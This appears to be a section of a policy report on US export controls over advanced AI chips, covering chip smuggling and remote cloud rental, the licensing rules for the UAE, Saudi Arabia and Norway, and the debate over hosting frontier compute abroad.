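
### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies can use restricted chips that smugglers bring into China, or they can log in to machines abroad that contain such chips.

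| Question | Smuggled chips | Chips rented remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Where do they run? | In China | At the landlord's site abroad |
| Was this lawful before November 2026? | No | Generally yes |
| Who can switch them off? | The Chinese user | The landlord |
| How can inspectors find a problem? | Count the chips | Check who the customers are |

Counting the racks in a data centre is a good way to check for smuggling, but it doesn't show who is using them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that preventing diversion was easy because inspectors could visit and do such a count. Patel and colleagues also favour inspections, since someone with physical access to a chip can fool software that reports its location. Egan told The Cipher Brief that inspections could manage smuggling fairly well and that she was more concerned about Chinese access through the cloud.

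Preventing that requires landlords to find out who their customers really are, much as banks must. Names are a poor guide to this; "Spring", for example, does not suggest a link to ByteDance, although there is no sign that Nscale was deceived. In a worse case, Patel and colleagues write, Huawei obtained most of the silicon for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through purchases by another company, Sophgo.

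Tencent's remote rental of 100,000 chips could have provided almost two-fifths as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China by the end of 2025. This assumes the chips were as powerful as those planned for Stargate UAE's first phase, which would make them equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. They may well have been slower, since the reported price comes to only $1.60 per chip-hour, compared with Microsoft's $2.70 at Narvik.

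Rental appeals to Washington because the provider can end it. A Chinese customer also takes on the risks that American firms face abroad. ByteDance's data in Norway is held by Nscale, a British company, under Norwegian law and on machines that depend on American suppliers. ByteDance's access now depends on Washington too, since American rules have required a licence for this kind of remote use since 16 November and Nscale must apply for one to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*.

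## What does American law require when chips are used abroad?

American law requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required one for chips in any foreign data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Whoever ships the chips or runs the site usually has to apply for these licences, so an American tenant seldom does. But the tenant still depends on the outcome of the application, and a landlord's other customers can now affect whether the chips arrive.

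### How an export licence works

The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department writes and enforces. They apply to Nvidia's best chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them, because the chips depend on American technology. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the product, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

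BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups, and a country can be in more than one. A:5 contains close partners such as Norway and Britain. D:4 contains countries, including Saudi Arabia, that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:1 contains countries that raise wider security concerns. D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Iran. Advanced chips generally need a licence to go to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5.

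The exporter applies for the licence and tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how many chips it wants to ship, who will receive them and who will use them. BIS normally consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments. It can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers some chip sales to China, shows that these conditions can include testing, a cap on volume, and checks on customers who log in remotely. Some goods instead qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to export without applying if the exporter meets its terms.

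The rules still apply after delivery. Sending chips on to a third country is a "reexport", and giving them to another company in the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require its own licence, so Humain could not simply sell its Nvidia chips to another Saudi company. A landlord that breaks the rules risks losing its next shipment.

For a long time these rules did not cover renting. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed American permission to buy advanced chips, but it could usually rent the same chips from a local provider without permission.

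### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where the world's AI chips would go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the chip licence requirement to the whole world and created another for model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the weights requirement covered closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, trained with more than 10^26 operations.

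Most countries, including the UAE, faced yearly limits on the chips they could import. Adamson (2025) noted in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* that they also had ways to get chips with fewer restrictions. A large cloud company with a general approval could build in many countries without a separate licence for each shipment. Under model conditions from the Bureau of Industry and Security, it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a list of favoured countries.

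The 25% limit counted chips that the company owned, so a company that rented chips from a foreign owner would probably not have used up its own allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security also told companies that if one firm owned the building, another owned the chips and a third had access to them, the owner of the chips should apply. If the rule had taken full effect, Humain's chips for Together AI would have counted against Humain's allocation or Saudi Arabia's. That would have given American firms a reason to rent abroad, but only until the host country's allocation ran out.

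Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, after protests from the chip industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS went back to requiring licences mainly for the D groups and for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever they operated.

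On the same day, BIS warned that companies might need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese firms. The warning applied only if the exporter or cloud provider knew, or had reason to know, that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider renting chips to an ordinary Chinese internet company could usually continue to do so.

### The first Blackwell approvals

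After the Diffusion Rule ended, older rules still required a licence to export chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Just Security gives the number as 35,000, enough for a 100 MW data centre in each country. Those figures are consistent only if each company could buy 35,000 chips, because 17,500 would need less than 60 MW even at 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

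The Commerce Department said the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It has not published the full conditions, but they included limits on Chinese remote access, according to Just Security. The department reportedly held back the approvals until it had pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment promises.

The approved quantity was far below the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size. Security worries within the government were one cause of the delay. The State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's relations with China.

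### The UAE's move to Country Group A:5

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. It explained the change in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The move made it easier to export many goods unrelated to AI to the UAE, including some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production and nuclear power.

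The change was more selective for chips. A country outside the D groups can normally import them without a licence, but BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and then exempted a list of approved buyers.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of advanced chips from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence, but must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or seek approval again |
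| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor | Licence, with a favourable review |
| Everyone else | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. For now, Stargate UAE qualifies because its owner, G42, and its future operators, OpenAI and Oracle, are all listed. Licensing should therefore no longer delay its chips, unless the two governments have agreed to keep a yearly limit. If G42 does not become an American company by the April deadline and BIS does not renew G42's approval, chips that G42 buys for the remaining 800 MW would need a licence again, even though both American operators are approved.

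Other companies can ask to join the list. According to Covington, the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and decides within 30 days. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review licences, have no formal part in that decision.

G42 can now receive new chips without a licence, so BIS can no longer use licence conditions to impose limits on customers, security requirements or reporting duties on those shipments. But the general rules on end users and end uses still apply. For instance, a shipment to a Chinese company's office in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence.

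### Did Washington give up too much?

The government argues that the UAE is a close military partner with a good system for controlling sensitive goods. BIS cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), and its investments in the United States, which BIS values at over $1 trillion. BIS adds that its export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to prevent diversion.

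A Just Security article argues that Washington made a large concession and got little in return. It identifies no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. G42 has promised to become majority-owned by American investors, which would give Washington more oversight, but it has not yet done so. The article also predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for the same treatment, which would spread sensitive technology further and make each later refusal harder.

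Doubts about China predate the rule. Adamson cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that G42 had secretly moved its Chinese investments to Lunate, a fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. If the report is right, he still oversaw those investments after G42's exit from China. Adamson wanted Washington to keep strict conditions on every chip shipment, including staff vetting, customer checks and regular reports. The July exemption makes such safeguards harder to impose.

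Critics also point to financial ties between the UAE and the president's family. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The sheikh controls G42, which gained from both those approvals and the July rule. Just Security writes that the ties "may also have helped" G42, but gives no direct evidence that they influenced either decision. The UAE's support in the war and its promised investments could explain the rule on their own. Still, the president's family has received money from the owner of a company that depends on the president's officials for chips, which is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed the outcome.

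Lawyers partly answered the critics. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) argues that press coverage exaggerated the change, because the rule mainly widened access to licence exceptions. BIS expects those exceptions to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also stresses that only approved entities can access the chips.

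This reply is right about the country as a whole, since an unlisted Emirati company gained no unrestricted access to chips. It is less convincing about G42, which was the critics' main concern. The number of applications is a poor measure of what changed, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips. The critics' worry about Chinese customers was more justified in July than it is now, because the November rule requires G42 to get a licence before providing them with large amounts of computing power. That rule doesn't restore the other security and reporting conditions.

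### The November rule on remote access

BIS released its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often use this procedure in emergencies. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

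The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that BIS had always written its own rules before.

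The central provision, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from a D:5 country or Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The provision applies worldwide, so it covers a data centre in Norway as well as one in the Gulf. The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

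#### What counts as significant?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It therefore takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold.

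Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Each chip planned for Stargate UAE's first phase is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so around 300 would be enough. At 2.2 kilowatts each, they would need about two-thirds of a megawatt. Almost any lease described so far would far exceed the threshold if the tenant were Chinese.

A site just below the threshold would be little use for training the largest models. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, a site with 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The site could still train smaller models or run finished ones for many users.

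BIS appears to count all of a site's Chinese customers together, since the threshold uses the word "aggregate". BIS also counts linked data centres together, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A landlord therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing one Chinese customer's work among several connected buildings. But a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated landlords, which would suit inference better than training.

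#### Existing customers and exempt uses

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a landlord imported chips for a European customer and later wants to rent them to a Chinese one, it needs a licence once it exceeds the threshold. Landlords that were already serving Chinese companies at that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of older deployments could be challenged.

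BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, because it considers them a smaller security threat. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. But the same chips can train a chatbot, so a company that relies on the exemption to rent them out would need to know what its customer was running.

Landlords must also investigate who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. It is easier to investigate a customer that rents thousands of chips under a five-year contract than one that signs up online and pays by the hour. BIS also needs enough staff to check the landlords' work, and Adamson noted that Google and Anthropic had called for more resources for the agency.

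#### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these five countries "higher-than-normal". Singapore, for example, is home to Megaspeed, a company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

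Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need the five-country licence. Stan reports that this exemption depends on monthly reports. Morrison Foerster says the exporter or other party transferring the chips must file them. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which must wait for Washington's approval to buy the same chips. But it does not let American companies rent freely to Chinese customers. Oracle's cancelled contract to provide Tencent with about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia would have needed a remote-access licence even though Oracle is American.

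BIS also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. Those threats give a host country a reason to supervise the companies that rent out computing power there.

#### The end of the control on model weights

The November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirement for model weights. BIS had never enforced that requirement, so the change made little immediate difference to developers. The export rules no longer have a special category for the weights of the most capable models. OpenAI can therefore copy a model to Abu Dhabi without a licence under such a category, but an unlisted Emirati company still needs a licence to import the chips that would run it.

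A licence requirement for model weights would have let the American government demand security measures before a developer sent a model abroad, though it would not have stopped a thief. The government now has to pursue that aim through chip licences or agreements with host countries. G42 no longer needs a chip licence, so the government has fewer options in Abu Dhabi than in Saudi Arabia.

### How the rules apply to three American tenants

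The first two cases below are leases described earlier. The third, a hypothetical American company in Malaysia, shows why it matters who owns the chips.

| Question | Together AI in Saudi Arabia | Microsoft in Norway | American company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does shipping chips to the site need a licence? | Yes | No | Not if the company buys its own chips |
| Who would apply? | The exporter | Nobody | The exporter, if a Malaysian landlord buys the chips |
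| Does the site need a licence to provide significant compute to Chinese companies? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a special licence for model weights? | No | No | No |

#### Together AI in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's upgrade, so exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Humain. Together AI is American, but that doesn't remove the requirement, because the exclusion for American companies applies only to the five countries in the November rule. Together AI doesn't apply for the licence, since Humain is buying the chips. It may still have to accept security and reporting duties that BIS imposes on Humain and Humain passes on in the lease.

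The November 2025 approval covers 35,000 chips, but Together AI's project alone needs 120,000. The first 7,000 could fit within that approval. Even if Humain gave Together AI all 35,000 approved chips, the remaining 85,000 would need further approval. Humain may have obtained more licences that have not been announced. If it has not, the US government still has to approve most of the project, and a change in relations with Saudi Arabia could delay it even if the building and power were ready.

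Together AI also has to watch its own customers. About 300 modern chips, or 0.25% of those planned for the site, could reach the Chinese threshold. Counting the chips each customer uses is simple when customers rent whole servers, but harder when thousands of them send requests to the same model and each uses a small share of many chips.

#### Microsoft in Norway

Because Norway is in Country Group A:5, Nscale can import chips for Microsoft at Narvik without a destination licence. OpenAI does not need one either if it uses those chips through Microsoft. This gives northern Europe an advantage over Saudi Arabia for American tenants that want to avoid export delays.

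Nscale's other customers include ByteDance, which has 2,304 chips at Glomfjord. Even if these were no faster than H100s, they would total about 36 million TPP, three times the threshold. Nscale therefore needs a licence by 17 February to continue, unless ByteDance uses the chips for exempt recommender systems.

Microsoft's chips could also be affected if Nscale linked the two sites. The licence covers chips going into a data centre with significant Chinese use, which on a plain reading includes chips meant for the site's other tenants. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. There is no public evidence that Nscale runs Narvik and Glomfjord as a single system, but a tenant in Microsoft's position would be wise to require that separation in its lease.

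#### An American company in Malaysia

An American cloud company that buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia needs no country licence, provided the exporter files the required reports. The company can put those chips in a rented building, because the landlord supplies only space and power.

Renting chips that a Malaysian landlord has bought is riskier. The exclusion covers American recipients and end users, but a landlord that owns and runs the machines could count as the end user, even if only an American tenant uses them. A cautious exporter would apply for a licence or ask BIS for advice before shipping. The question would not arise if an American neocloud bought the chips. The rule therefore favours American ownership of the hardware, although avoiding the expense of buying it is one of the main reasons for leasing.

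### What could Congress change?

A later administration could undo the November rule as easily as this one abandoned the Diffusion Rule, so some members of Congress want to put controls on remote access into law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

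The November rule has made the bill less urgent for some of its purposes. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But BIS has narrowed, not abandoned, its old view that cloud access is not an export. A law could give the agency firmer authority over rentals below the threshold or involving other kinds of technology.

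The Chip Security Act, which was still before Congress in March 2026, would require security mechanisms on chips to combat smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill that month. SIA (2026) called the mechanisms untested and "potentially infeasible", and warned that they could damage trust in American chips. Foreign data center owners might indeed hesitate to buy chips that send information to the US government. A mechanism that checked a chip's location could expose smuggling but would not show who was using the chip remotely.

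## Should frontier compute be hosted abroad, and on what conditions?

Most people in the American debate accept some AI data centres abroad, but they disagree about how many, where and for what work. They disagree most about frontier compute, the capacity that develops or runs the most capable models. Supporters of the Gulf deals want the region's electricity and money. Opponents think chips are too scarce to send there, and a third group would lease mainly from allied democracies. The evidence from 2026 favours the opponents on scarcity, because chips are harder to get than buildings with the electricity to run them, but that could change around 2028.

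### The case for the Gulf deals

Patel and colleagues published one of the fullest defences of hosting compute in the Gulf in May 2025, the day after the American and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus. They argued that the Gulf could provide power while American grids were reaching their limits, pay for data centres in both countries, and tie itself more closely to American technology. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the White House advisers who led the negotiations, made much the same case in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the agreement "extremely smart", though his company stands to gain from it. The economist Tyler Cowen supported it more hesitantly, thinking that local opposition would stop the United States from building fast enough, according to the policy newsletter ChinaTalk, which collected these reactions.

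The Gulf can supply a useful amount of power, but not enough to replace American construction. Gulf countries generated just over 800 TWh of electricity in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Running the full 5 GW campus for a year would take about 44 TWh, or roughly 5% of that. But they cite a forecast that AI data centres worldwide will draw more than 100 GW by 2030. A constant draw of 100 GW would use about 880 TWh a year, more than the whole region generated in 2023.

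Gulf money helps some companies much more than others. Patel and colleagues argued that Gulf investors have cheaper capital than American hyperscalers and will accept speculative projects that the hyperscalers' finance chiefs would refuse. Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, wanted Washington to loosen its chip limits partly to attract this money, and noted that MGX planned to put about $7 billion into the American Stargate project. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, questioned in ChinaTalk whether American AI was short of money. If the biggest companies could already afford every available chip, new investors would only bid against them. That is a good objection for Amazon or Microsoft, but Together AI could hardly have paid for its Saudi chips alone.

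Paying for factories can increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that large customers have offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips. A Gulf fund that pays for a data centre in Riyadh helps supply much less directly, by adding to demand that chipmakers already struggle to meet.

Sacks defended the third benefit, closer ties to American technology, by arguing that China surely wished it had made these deals. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, replied that the Gulf's alternative to American chips was no chips, because Huawei could not make enough for export. Patel and colleagues agreed about Huawei but concluded that Washington should win these customers before China had chips to sell them. It is uncertain how long the customers would stay. Mowshowitz pointed out that a programmer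 can often switch to another AI model by changing a few lines of code. Replacing a data center's chips is much harder, so the tie probably lasts about as long as the hardware does.

### The case for keeping chips at home

A week before the deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued the opposing view in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, published in Foreign Policy. They wrote that every major AI company was already trying to buy every chip it could find, so any chip sold to a Gulf company would leave one fewer for an American company. They considered worries about the American electricity supply "overblown". Regulators could speed up permits, they argued, and if that failed, companies could find energy in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway.

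Even so, they did not want to ban Gulf data centres. They would have let American companies build some with local partners such as G42, but kept the largest and most sophisticated ones out of the region. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

Opponents also worry that foreign sites make it easier for American politicians not to fix slow permitting and weak grids. Mowshowitz called the Gulf deals a second-best solution to a power shortage that the United States had chosen not to fix. A company that can get electricity in Abu Dhabi has less reason to lobby for it in Texas. But the foreign leases are too small to relieve much of the pressure for reform. All the announced leases total less than 6% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in the United States in 2027. Leasing abroad could even add to the pressure,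 since Together AI's chief executive publicly blamed American moratoriums when he announced the Saudi lease.

### Are chips or powered buildings scarcer?

A foreign data center adds to the world's compute only if its chips would otherwise have sat unused for lack of a powered site. The scarcity argument for hosting abroad therefore depends on whether chips or powered sites run out first.

In 2026 most of the evidence points to chips as the main limit on new AI capacity. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, concluded in March that the limit had become a lack of chip factories. They expected AI to take nearly 60% of the 3-nanometre output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, in 2026, and 86% in 2027. They also expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand for two years, because it first has to build more factory space. The high-bandwidth memory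 used in AI chips is also short. Epoch AI found that all three big suppliers had effectively sold out, and it expected the shortage to last through 2027.

Chiam and colleagues also estimated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre smartphone production to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, provided that enough memory and packaging were available. At 3.1 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 2.2 GW, slightly more than all the foreign leases that American tenants have announced. A slump in smartphone sales could therefore add more to the world's compute than those leases combined.

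TSMC's own assessment is especially useful because it accounts for electricity supply. In October the company said it checks its customers' finances, construction progress and access to power when it plans new factories, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. It had also sent a team to inspect American sites. After these checks, demand still exceeded what TSMC could make, and it expected a tighter supply in 2027. TSMC was trying to reassure investors, so it had a reason to stress demand. But it is also spending at least $60 billion on expansion this year and would lose heavily if its customers could not power their chips.

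Some of the evidence suggests that power is a bottleneck. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying in June that supply was only "a little bit tight". On the same occasion, Wei named electricity and chip production as leading bottlenecks, according to Digitimes. Microsoft's chief executive has also called power his company's biggest problem. But a single company can lack buildings for its chips even when the industry as a whole is short of chips.

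The two camps have partly swapped positions on what limits the supply of compute. SemiAnalysis supported the Gulf deals in 2025 because they would relieve a power shortage, but its analysts now describe a chip shortage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy stressed chips in 2025, but a year later they wrote, in a Carnegie paper with Tawil, that physical constraints would prevent the United States from building alone. The chip shortage weakens any claim that foreign sites add to the world's compute.

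However, American companies can still use chips that are exported. Together AI could rent a chip in Riyadh, for example, although another American company may have lost the chance to buy it. If G42 keeps a chip for its own cloud, as it would with its own share of up to 100,000 a year, American companies have one fewer to use. The scarcity argument is therefore stronger against selling chips to Gulf companies for their own use than against leasing capacity from them.

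It may also weaken just as the largest foreign sites open. TSMC said on its October earnings call that its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and that it would add another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. If Texas keeps its permit freeze, American sites could run short of power at about the same time. G42 aims to finish the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE in October 2028, and by then that capacity might be additional.

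### Leasing mainly from allies

The Carnegie paper makes the fullest case for the third position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose "compute coalition" of democracies that would build data centres in one another's countries and secure the materials and equipment that AI needs. Members would still work with the Gulf but not rely on it. Canada and northern Europe have hydropower and cool climates, and Australia has sun and land. Allies also have money. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Spreading sites among several countries would also limit the damage from any one attack or dispute.

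A shortage of chips weakens this argument less than it weakens the case for hosting compute in the Gulf. The paper argues for putting a larger share of AI capacity in democracies, not for faster building worldwide. Sending a chip to Finland instead of Abu Dhabi serves that aim even if the world's total capacity stays the same.

The best reply is that most allies build too slowly. Projects in Britain and Germany take at least a year longer than in the UAE, and Norway has paused new grid reservations for data centres. The paper itself found that Europe's major reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's site in Indiana, and that Australia had no large AI cluster.

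Phillips-Robins and colleagues answer that governments can shorten these delays. They cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the American and European grids could take about 110 GW of new data centres if those centres cut their demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. This is a strong argument for reform, but if the measure worked in the United States, American companies would have less need to go abroad.

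Egan trusts a much smaller group of countries. She would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies because training might produce dangerous abilities that nobody expected. If the United States ran short of electricity, she would turn to Australia and Britain. Her model is Pine Gap, a secret facility in the Australian desert that the American and Australian governments set up by treaty in 1966 and staff together. A similar site for AI would reduce the risks of theft and political pressure, but it would need a large new power supply in a remote place, so it is a poor solution to a shortage in the next year or two.

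### Which work could go abroad?

Egan more broadly proposes sorting work by sensitivity. Partner countries, including the Gulf states, would get computing power below the frontier, while the most advanced training would stay at home or with close allies. Brookings also wants Washington to decide which work can go to which countries, and on what terms. In August 2026, it announced a project to develop a framework over the following nine months.

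A rule that restricts training but not inference would let some sensitive work through. Brookings counts inference for research as part of frontier model development, because researchers have to run an unfinished model to test and improve it. An ordinary commercial service can also be sensitive if it runs a closed model. It therefore makes more sense to ask what someone could steal from a site than whether the site trains models.

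The dividing line would also have to change over time. According to Egan, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so after two years a developer needs only an eighth as much. A model that belongs at home today might be safe to run abroad in 2028, when its rivals have caught up. A fixed limit on computing power would eventually allow training runs abroad that should stay at home, while keeping older models at home after they had become safe to run abroad.

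Commercial incentives work against this kind of sorting. Training is the easiest work to move to a distant site with spare power, but it is the work Egan most wants to keep at home. Moving routine inference abroad would free American sites for sensitive training if power were the main shortage, but for now the main shortage is chips, so companies would have none to put in the freed sites.

### Other proposed conditions

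The table lists the main proposals and whether they applied anywhere in December 2026.

| Condition | What it would achieve | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training and unreleased models stay at home | Keeps the most valuable weights away from foreign landlords | No |
| American companies operate foreign sites | Gives them control of the software, staff and customers | Agreed for Stargate UAE, but not a general rule |
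| Security standards and inspections | Make theft harder and help to expose missing chips | Partly, through conditions on some export licences |
| Checks on where chips are | Reveal smuggling | Only in some shipments |
| A cap on the share of computing power abroad | Limits dependence on host countries | No |
| Spare capacity at home | Keeps important services running if a foreign site closes | No |
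| Fast-track approval among allies | Shortens reviews of cross-border investment | No joint scheme, only national ones |

Requiring American firms to operate the data centers helps protect against careless or dishonest landlords. Schneider wanted American hyperscalers to have an "off-switch" for any chips that went to the UAE. An operator could use the switch to lock out customers and erase the models, but could not stop the host government from entering the building or cutting the power. American operation also would not protect the site against an attack from outside.

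Inspections depend on having enough inspectors. Egan found that the licensing workload at BIS had doubled in ten years, while its staff still used computer systems from the early 2000s. Schneider recalled a former official telling him in 2022 that the Commerce Department had only two people in China to inspect sites. Mowshowitz said that counting racks, as Sacks proposed, would not be enough, because a smuggler could replace the chips inside with dummies. An inspector would have to open some of the servers or verify the chips' identity electronically.

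Trackers could reduce this work. Hussain cites a 2025 Reuters report that American officials had secretly put trackers in some chip shipments, and suggests openly requiring them for sales to the UAE. How much the UAE could import each year would then depend on how well it had accounted for earlier shipments. Washington gave up much of this leverage in July 2026, when it let G42 and several American companies import chips without a licence.

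A cap on each company would affect small companies most. Suppose Washington revived the AI Diffusion Rule's 25% limit and counted rented chips towards it. If all of Together AI's present 125 MW or so is in favoured countries, the company could add only about 42 MW in Saudi Arabia, instead of 250 MW. The same rule would barely affect Microsoft. If the main worry is that the United States as a whole will depend on foreign sites, a national limit would make more sense.

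Phillips-Robins and colleagues want allied governments to fast-track their security reviews of one another's AI investments. This would help a company that wants to buy or build a data centre abroad. It would help a tenant less, because renting chips often involves no investment to review. Faster reviews also wouldn't shorten the wait for electricity, which is the main delay in northern Norway and at Loughton, where priority in the grid queue would help more.

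### One 250 MW lease, two uses

Suppose an American company wants to rent 250 MW from a state-backed landlord in the Gulf, with 120,000 chips that the landlord owns. The company is hypothetical, but the deal's size and the landlord's ownership of the chips match Together AI's Saudi lease.

The company plans to start by serving an openly released model, so theft of the weights would not matter. It could use machines elsewhere to serve customers who have sensitive data or private versions of the model. It would also need to check its customers for Chinese ownership because of the November rule.

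The larger risk is that an attack or a dispute closes the site. The company could prepare by reserving 50 MW in the United States, equal to a fifth of the site's capacity, for its most important customers. At the price Microsoft pays IREN, the reserve would cost about $485 million a year, or nearly a tenth of the revenue that Together AI and Humain expect from their site. The company could recover some of this by running low-priority work on the reserve and stopping it in an emergency. With these precautions, and checks that the chips have not been moved, Washington would have little security reason to refuse the lease.

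A year later, the company wants to use the site to train an unreleased model. The hardware would be more than adequate. If each chip equals about 2.5 H100s and the company can link them all, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days, and about nine times as many in a 90-day run. The machines would now hold unreleased weights and the company's training methods. Someone could steal the model before the company had finished testing it for dangerous abilities.

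The company could make hosting abroad safer by buying its own chips, employing its own staff and guards, and keeping other tenants out. But it would have to pay roughly $7.3 billion for equipment, and the landlord would still control the building and its power supply.

The reserve would also be much less useful. If the site closed, saved copies would protect most of the finished work, but a run that needed 90 days on the whole site would need about 450 days on a fifth of the capacity. The case against training at a Gulf site is strong. Training in Norway or Australia would be easier to justify because the company would face less danger from missiles and the host government, provided the landlord's staff could not access the machines.

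Both uses could run on the same chips in the same building, so approving the first would not prevent the second. Washington would need the export licence to limit how many chips the company could link for one job and to require regular reports on how it used them. The landlord would probably receive the licence and would have to include the limit in its tenant's lease.

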